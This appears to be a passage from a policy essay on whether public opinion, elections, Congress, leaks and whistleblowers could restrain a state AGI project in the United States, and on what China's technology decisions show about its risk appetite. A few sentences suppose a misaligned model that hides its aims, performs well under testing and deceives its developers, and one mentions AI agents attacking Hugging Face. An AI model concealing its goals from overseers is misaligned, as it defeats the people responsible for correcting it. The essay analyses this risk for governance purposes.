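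Inspections of data centres, as in Plan A, would probably work better than inspections for germ weapons, which can be hidden in a small laboratory. But an AGI project doesn't need a test that instruments can detect from another continent, as they can a nuclear explosion.

Misalignment could make officials see an AI system as less useful. Nixon's advisers disliked biological weapons partly because nobody could control where they spread, and a misaligned AI would be even harder to direct. Generals who watched it disobey orders in an exercise might decide they didn't want it. But they wouldn't have that reason to stop if the model hid its aims and performed well.

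## Do elections and public opinion slow a state program or speed it up?

Voters can stop a program that officials still want. In 1963, after years of protest about fallout, the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although many of its military leaders still valued the tests.

Public opinion can slow a state program only if people learn about a risk, care about it, know who could reduce it, and can put pressure on that person while there is still time. If people's greatest fear is a rival, the same pressure speeds the program up.

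### Baby teeth and the test ban

Strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, behaves like calcium in the body, so it collects in children's bones and teeth. In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission secretly gathered human bones, including those of dead babies, to measure it. In December 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St. Louis began asking parents for the baby teeth their children lost, and eventually collected about 320,000.

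A baby tooth absorbs most of its strontium before birth and during infancy, so teeth from children born in different years show how exposure has changed. The first results, published in 1961, showed that exposure was rising. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

The survey avoided official secrecy because the evidence was in people's homes. Parents also knew that the President was responsible for the decision to test and could cancel the next one. In November 1961 about 50,000 women in some 60 American cities demonstrated against testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

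No single election produced the 1963 test ban treaty. Adlai Stevenson proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests in the 1956 presidential campaign and lost by a landslide to Eisenhower, who suspended testing two years later. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened the American and Soviet governments, which also hoped a ban would make it harder for other countries to build the bomb. Kennedy also had to persuade the American public. Mail to Congress reportedly ran about 15 to 1 against a ban before he and a citizens' group campaigned for it, and by September 1963 polls showed roughly 80 percent in favour.

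The treaty was also easier for the armed forces to accept because it allowed underground tests. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous underground program, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Public pressure ended most of the fallout, which people could measure, but weapons development continued out of public view. A campaign against a state AGI project could have similarly limited success, preventing a public release but not training or military use.

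### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans understood that a rocket powerful enough to launch it could probably carry a bomb to their cities. A secret report to Eisenhower soon warned that the country might be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack by 1959 or 1960, and its main conclusions leaked to the *Washington Post* in December. Politicians began to talk of a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a promise to close it.

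The missile gap was in America's favour. U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found little sign of a large missile force. But their coverage was incomplete, and Eisenhower kept the flights secret, so he could not use the photographs to answer his critics. By September 1961, with the help of satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 long-range Soviet missiles, though the true number ready to fire was probably about four.

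Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap. The build-up continued anyway, and the United States ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. When White House staff argued for far fewer, McNamara reportedly answered that 950 was the lowest number Congress would accept.

Voters heard of a danger, cared about it, blamed the administration and rewarded candidates who promised to act. Every step of accountability worked, but the danger was mostly imaginary. Secrecy made the mistake more likely, because anyone could follow Sputnik in the news while only a few officials could see the photographs.

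Many Americans may now be making a similar mistake about AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that in June 2026, 36 percent thought China was ahead of the United States in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was ahead, and a third were not sure. The strongest models at the time came from American companies. Many people would be ready to believe a candidate who promised a crash program to catch up, and the best evidence that the United States was not behind might again be classified.

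### What Americans say about slowing AI

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, held that view in an AP-NORC poll in late September. YouGov (2026) had found 65 percent in a poll that ended on 1 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Amodei called for a slowdown. The pollsters use different methods, but their similar results suggest that the summer's news did not change this opinion much.

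Other measures of public concern have risen slightly. The share of people who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 50 percent in June 2025 to 52 percent a year later, according to Pew Research Center (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* found that 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent a month earlier.

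Opinion is less settled when the questions mention other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that asked people to weigh careful development against keeping ahead of countries like China. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most people wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also said the United States must develop it faster than China.

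| Question, shortened | Who answered, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Too fast 64%, too slowly 8%, about right 27% |
| Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Which matters more, safe and responsible AI or staying ahead of the world? | The same Reuters/Ipsos poll | Safe 73%, ahead 23% |
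| Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | Fox News, registered voters, December 2025 | Carefully about 80%, rapidly about 20% |
| How important is it that the US leads the world in AI? | Pew Research Center, 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | Extremely or very 43%, somewhat 34%, not too or not at all 22% |
| Should AI slow down? Must the US develop it faster than China? | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | A majority for each |

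In the CBS poll, fewer than a quarter of people chose staying ahead when they had to choose between that and safety. When asked about American leadership on its own, more than three-quarters called it at least somewhat important. Since a majority chose safety and a majority valued leadership, some people must have done both. They may want every country to slow down while America stays ahead, which is reasonable, but Washington can't achieve that without China's cooperation. A president who wanted to race could cite this poll, and so could a senator who wanted a pause.

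Gallup found something similar in the 1950s, when a test ban that included the Soviet Union was much more popular than stopping alone.

These questions also make caution easy to support, since few people will say they are against "safe and responsible" development. None of them covers whether people would accept China reaching AGI first in return for a safer American system, which is the choice a state project might face. People do seem to care less about competition than about control of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

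Americans have little trust in businesses, the Trump administration or either party on AI. Gallup (2026) found that only 27 percent trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Tech Oversight (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, published a December 2025 poll of about 1,800 people. In it, 36 percent trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 55 percent trusted it not a lot or not at all. The Democrats do little better. Labow reports that 23 percent trust them more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent trust neither.

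Most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major part in setting safety standards. But people can want the government to regulate AI companies without wanting it to build AGI, and these polls did not measure support for a state AGI program.

The polls also suggest what people would press a government to do. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73 percent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent a high risk to many jobs, and 33 percent a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third is a large share for such an extreme danger, but more people worry about jobs. A state project could address that worry by keeping its AI off the market, but that would not make the AI any safer.

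### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026) reports in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* that they have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats.

AI was a secondary issue in the US midterms. Voters were angry mainly about high prices, the Iran war and government corruption, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. AI had more influence where people lived near data centres. Mint's *US midterm election results* reports that Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost after struggling to overcome anger over data centres, and that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants to pause new ones until the state has stronger rules. Some Republican candidates had distanced themselves from the administration's support for data centres, according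 to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

Communities also voted directly on roughly 45 ballot measures about data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). These voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Navigator Research found that people preferred protecting consumers from higher costs and environmental damage to simply slowing or stopping construction, so a company that paid for its own power might win many of them over.

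A town that refuses a data centre slows AI a little, whatever its reasons. Residents can also hold officials accountable unusually directly, because they know what someone wants to build, who will approve it and when. A state project could avoid much of this resistance by building on federal land, where local zoning rules usually don't apply.

The day after the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda. A man who said he had terminal lung cancer replied, asking her to reconsider because AI research might save his life, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. If a state project kept a medically useful AI to itself, people like him would have a good reason to demand its release.

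On 2 December Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and demanded the same two measures (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). He also favours part-public ownership of the big AI companies, so at least one prominent supporter of state control wants AI to slow down.

Ansari and Sanders already had a bill. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced it in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the main terms:

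- A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write and enforce safety rules.
- Until the department was fully staffed and had its rules in place, nobody could train or modify a system that used at least 10^25 operations, or deploy an unreleased one.
- Superintelligence would be illegal, and people who recklessly broke some of the provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

The staffing condition could make this a long pause. The government's existing AI testers have struggled to hire and keep experts, and a president who disliked the law could leave many of the new department's posts unfilled, though one who wanted to race would have reason to fill them quickly with people who shared his view. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in early December, and they lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them.

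### What the new majority can do

The old Congress did very little about AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that Congress had no consensus in September and that Trump still opposed regulation. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the House left until November.

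The new Congress will find it hard to pass a pause. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If Democrats win no more Senate seats, they would need at least 13 Republican senators, and they would need about 35 Republicans in the House. They would also need every Democrat, and their new members range from democratic socialists to moderates from states that Trump won. Republican voters' doubts about AI might persuade some Republicans in Congress to support a pause, but probably not that many.

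From January the majority can investigate the administration, challenge its nominees and block its bills, as The Indian Express's *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) explains. Committees can also demand documents and question company executives under oath. These powers could slow a planned state project that needed a new law.

A state project would depend on Congress more than a private company does. Congress can stop a company only by passing a law, which the President can veto, but a state project needs public money every year, and either chamber can refuse to approve it. Congress ended the supersonic airliner this way, against Nixon's wishes. An AGI project would be harder to defund, because few members would want the blame for letting China win, and a president could hide part of the cost in the classified defence budget.

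### Voting on a project nobody can see

Suppose a state project finishes a dangerous model in January 2027 and replaces it with a better one every six months. Americans next elect a Congress in November 2028, and by the time its members take their seats in January 2029, the project has reached its fifth model. The campaign against nuclear fallout had much longer, with more than twelve years between the first Nevada test and the 1963 test ban treaty.

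Outsiders would also struggle to find evidence, because an AI that deceives its developers leaves no physical trace comparable to the strontium that nuclear tests left in children's teeth. The public would probably learn of the problem only if it caused damage outside the project or an insider disclosed it.

Secrecy can also distort what voters ask for. The government could classify its near misses, while China would have good reason to announce its successes. Voters would then hear more about the danger of falling behind than about the danger of losing control of AGI, and they might push a careful president to go faster, as the public pushed Eisenhower after Sputnik.

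Elections can still influence officials before anyone votes. A president who expects the truth to come out may avoid a risk that would ruin him or his party later. But he might be more afraid of being blamed for losing to China. A president in his last term has less to fear from voters in either case.

### Leaks, committees and whistleblowers

A leak can reach the public within days, so it is better suited than an election to influencing a fast project. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo forces the White House to set up its oversight committee. Real leaks have usually taken longer to change policy. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress took two years to end the practice. Leaks don't always encourage caution. A report leaked to the *Washington Post* in 1957 helped create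 the mistaken belief in a "missile gap" between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Members of congressional committees can learn secrets without a leak, but they may be unable to do much with them. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong, but classification rules kept him from saying so. The defense secretary can also limit reports on the most sensitive defense programs to the chair and senior opposition member of each oversight committee.

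The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. Few members follow his example, partly because their own chamber can still punish them.

A whistleblower at an intelligence agency can complain to its inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has a week to pass it to Congress. A warning about a state AGI project could therefore reach Congress before the project finished its next model. But in 2019, the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Congress received it about six weeks after the whistleblower filed it.

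The law covers complaints about serious problems and abuses but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A researcher at a state project who suspected misalignment might have only ambiguous test results, and the project's leaders could call the complaint a disagreement about how much risk to accept. Congress would have trouble settling the argument by itself, because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and the government's AI testers now answer to the President.

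## What do China's technology decisions show about its appetite for risk?

China's leaders don't face competitive elections, and no opposition party can investigate a program that goes wrong. They still worry about public anger and have slowed several technologies because of it, but they have also accepted some serious dangers. Officials everywhere claim to put safety first, so these decisions are a better guide than official statements to China's risk appetite, meaning how much possible harm it accepts for an expected gain.

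### The missile test of 1966

On 27 October 1966 China launched a DF-2A missile with a live nuclear warhead. It flew roughly 900 kilometres across the country's north-west and exploded at the Lop Nor test site. If the missile had failed in flight, it could have scattered radioactive material over an inhabited area or, at worst, exploded there.

Mao Zedong and Premier Zhou Enlai authorized the 1966 test of a nuclear-armed missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, which corrects a story that young militants had fired the missile. Party leaders had planned the test well in advance. A book extract in ThePrint says they decided on it soon after China's first nuclear explosion, in 1964. Our China Story's *China's first nuclear-armed missile successfully detonated* explains that they wanted a flight because ground tests could not fully reproduce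 the conditions a warhead would meet in the air. Engineers reportedly took some precautions, including flights without nuclear material and a self-destruct system.

The Soviet Union had flown a nuclear-armed missile over its own territory in 1956, and the United States had fired one from a submarine over the Pacific in 1962. The Chinese test is therefore good evidence that Mao would endanger citizens for a working deterrent, but it does little to show that China took more risks than its rivals.

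A more recent case is the Long March 5B rocket, which launched parts of China's space station. Between 2020 and 2022, its roughly 20-tonne main stage fell back to Earth uncontrolled after each of four flights. Other countries usually steer objects that large into the ocean. The risk to any one person was tiny, but China accepted exposing people in many countries to it.

### Fast trains and the Wenzhou crash

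China opened its first 350 km/h railway in 2008. By the end of 2010 the Railways Ministry counted more than 8,000 kilometres of high-speed line, including upgraded older track. On 23 July 2011 lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou. The signals wrongly showed a clear track, and one train ran into the back of another, killing 40 people.

Workers buried part of the wreckage almost at once, and many people online accused officials of hiding evidence. The government's investigation later blamed a badly designed signalling system and found fault with 54 officials. The railway ministry, which both built and ran the railways, had put the system into service without proper checks.

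On 10 August the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered lower speeds, safety inspections and a halt to approvals of new railway projects. Trains on lines designed for 250 km/h, for example, slowed to 200. Part of the slowdown was planned before the crash, since a new railways minister had announced in April that the fastest trains would run at 300 km/h instead of 350. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 in September 2017. Construction recovered much sooner, and the network reached about 48,000 kilometres by the end of 2024. The government slowed the trains for six years without giving up its plan to build the world's largest network.

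### Reactors, crops and cars

Five days after the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan on 11 March 2011, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones. It lifted the freeze in October 2012, but only for plants on the coast. Work continued on most of the reactors already under construction. This is an unusual case of Beijing slowing down without first having a disaster of its own.

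Officials took much longer over genetically modified food. In 2009 the Agriculture Ministry issued safety certificates for two kinds of insect-resistant rice but did not approve them for commercial planting. It did not license companies to sell modified maize and soybean seed until December 2023. Xi Jinping told officials in 2013 to be bold in research and careful in putting it to use, and warned against letting foreign companies dominate the market. China meanwhile imported large amounts of modified soybeans for animal feed and cooking oil.

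The restrictions on cars came after an accident on 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province and three university students died. The car's driver-assistance system had been in control until a few seconds before the crash. On 16 April the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising "autonomous driving" and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. In September it proposed compulsory safety standards, intended to take effect in 2027. But in December 2025 the ministry approved the first two car models that could drive themselves under limited conditions.

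| Restriction | Who decided | How long it lasted | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower train speeds | Railways Ministry, then State Council | About six years on the fastest line | Construction of new lines |
| No new nuclear approvals | State Council | 19 months, longer inland | Reactors already under construction |
| No commercial planting of modified food staples | Agriculture Ministry, with guidance from Xi | 14 years from the rice certificates to the first maize and soybean licences | Research and imports |
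| Limits on driver assistance | Industry ministry | Since April 2025 | Development of more automated cars |

In each case the state restricted use while development or construction continued. A similar policy for AGI would keep it away from the public without stopping anyone from building it.

### What the AI rules restrict

China's main rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require companies to assess the security of any public service that could influence opinion and to register it with the authorities. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August. Registration then became routine, and more than 300 services had registered by the end of 2024. Headlines carried by Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) show Shanghai and Beijing still adding a few at a time in mid-2026.

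The rules do not cover research or internal systems that the public cannot use. A company can therefore train a powerful model and use it for its own research without going through this review.

A technical standard published in February 2024 shows what the reviewers care about. Companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the 31 risks the standard lists concern politics, discrimination, commercial violations or personal rights, starting with content that incites people to overthrow the state. A model could pass this test while hiding its aims from its developers. Chinese officials know about that danger, because a safety framework published with government backing in 2024 mentions the loss of human control over AI, but the framework isn't binding.

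Rules on AI services that imitate human personalities followed on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft addressed emotional dependence, for example by requiring a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human response when a user talked about suicide. ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable customized humanlike agents before the rules began, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). These measures show real caution, and some are stricter than American practice, but they concern chatbots' effects on their users.

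The government restricts some products but wants people to use AI almost everywhere. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. An industry official told a conference that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI (Global Times, *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*, 2026). That figure measures something different from the plan's targets, so it doesn't show whether the plan is on schedule. On 16 October 2026 a State Council meeting called for deepening the plan, though high costs were still holding some businesses back.

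Many Chinese companies also let anyone download their models, which the state cannot then recall. If Beijing thought its best current models might cause a catastrophe, it would presumably have stopped this practice.

### How the push for domestic chips can slow AI

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, used Huawei's only for running the model, and missed its planned May launch. The report relied on unnamed sources and also attributed the delay to slow data preparation, so the chips may explain only part of it.

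If the account is right, the government delayed a frontier model by trying to make the country stronger. Like bureaucratic delay, this delay probably didn't make the model safer.

Beijing seems willing to keep accepting this trade-off. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could legally buy, because China was building its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He thought China was probably many years behind. Bessent belongs to the government that restricts the chips, so he has a reason to say the restrictions work. Chinese companies may also have ordered few chips because they fear Washington will cut them off again.

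The policy could eventually speed China up. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that American export controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Domestic chips had 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Chinese chipmakers aim to increase advanced chip production fivefold within one or two years. They still can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, so they use older ones that produce a larger share of defective chips.

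### Order at home, standing abroad

One explanation of this record is that Beijing avoids risk when an accident could threaten social order but accepts it when China's strategic standing is at stake. This fits the missile test, the limits on driver assistance and the chatbot rules. It also explains why the AI rules exempt internal research, where a failure would be less visible and a success might help China compete.

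Other cases fit this explanation less well. High-speed rail mattered for both public order and national standing, and the government slowed the trains but kept building. Concern about foreign companies was a reason for caution over genetically modified crops, so strategic rivalry does not always make Beijing bold. The chip policy has a bold aim but slows AI. The explanation can also be made to fit almost any decision after the fact, since most large technologies affect both public order and national power.

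The timing of the decisions is easier to check. Beijing tightened control of the trains, reactors and cars within weeks of a highly visible accident in each case. With the crops, public distrust was enough to bring tighter control without an accident. Beijing can clearly act fast after a warning, but there might be no warning that an AGI is misaligned.

The explanation is weakest for AGI. An AI that nobody could control would threaten the Communist Party's hold on the country, but a foreign AGI would threaten its position abroad. These cases don't show which threat the leadership would take more seriously, because none of them forced it to choose between a powerful new weapon and its own survival.

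### Zero-COVID

For almost three years China tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. At first this saved many lives. By 2022 the virus spread too easily for the policy to work well, but Xi had praised it as proof that China's system was superior, and local officials could lose their jobs over an outbreak. Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people to their homes for about two months that spring.

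In this case, the cautious policy itself threatened social order. In late November, after a fire killed ten people in an apartment building in Urumqi, protesters in several cities blamed lockdown measures for trapping the victims, and some called for Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were probably not the only reason, since local governments were running out of money and the virus was already escaping control.

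After following a very cautious policy, the government reopened suddenly and recklessly. Winter was beginning, only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster dose, and pharmacies soon ran out of fever medicine. The government had also never approved the most effective foreign vaccines for general use. It reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks. Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated in *JAMA Network Open* that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths in two months among people aged 30 and over, though the figure is uncertain because they inferred it from limited data.

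Concern for prestige kept a cautious policy going after its drawbacks had changed, and then fear of disorder helped end it before the country was ready. A simple contrast between domestic caution and strategic boldness can't explain this. If Xi announced a halt to AGI development, it might be unusually strict while he supported it, but it might also end within days, before anyone had finished the safety work.

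The start of the epidemic exposed another weakness, which was that local officials had good reason to keep bad news from their superiors. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the new illness. The managers of a Chinese AGI project could also be tempted to hide bad news if their model started to behave strangely.

### Is China racing for AGI?

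Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and public services. They are competing to make models cheaper, spread their use and put them into robots, while trying to make their own chips. He accepts that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building AGI.

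Spending supports him to some extent. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But Chinese companies have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips, so we can't tell from their spending how much they would spend without those limits.

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, take the opposing view in *Wuhan's AI Development*. They argue that China is looking for a different route to AGI, in which AI learns by working in the physical world and may borrow ideas from the human brain. Many Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will be enough. If this argument is right, the robots and factories that Chan treats as an alternative to AGI could be part of an attempt to reach it.

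Official statements don't clearly show how much risk China will accept. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean AGI or just general-purpose AI, and in the same statement the Politburo also told officials to guard against risks. Beijing's city government has published a plan to promote the technology, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence works on it openly.

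Chan has the better case about the near term. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two years would probably buy every H200 it could and worry about self-sufficiency later. China's weak demand for the chips suggests that its leaders expect a longer contest or don't believe in a decisive moment. The Georgetown evidence is a good reason not to assume that this will last. Chinese companies trail the best American models by several months and could develop something close to AGI whether or not their government had planned for it.

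*AI 2027* assumes that a Chinese project is racing to build AGI. If China isn't racing yet, an American state project might prompt it to start.

### The talks with the United States

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. Former officials cited in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. For that reason, the talks may appeal more to American negotiators than to Chinese ones.

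Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they would meet again by November.

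The White House called its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". The two governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), otherwise promise almost the same things. Two days later, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

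On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this promise appeared in no written statement, and it is unclear what would count as a major operation or as involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies, which could leave a human commander little time to do more than approve.

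The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Three days before the leaders met, Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China threatened to retaliate.

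UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that officials had scheduled the next round of AI talks for 27 November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the planned round, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be useful, but it would not cover developers' internal use of their systems.

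The announced terms do not limit training or computing power, or give either side the right to inspect the other's data centres. The incident channel is the most practical part, because a warning about an escaped AI would help both countries. However, officials in Beijing or Washington can use it to report only the incidents they hear about and decide to admit.
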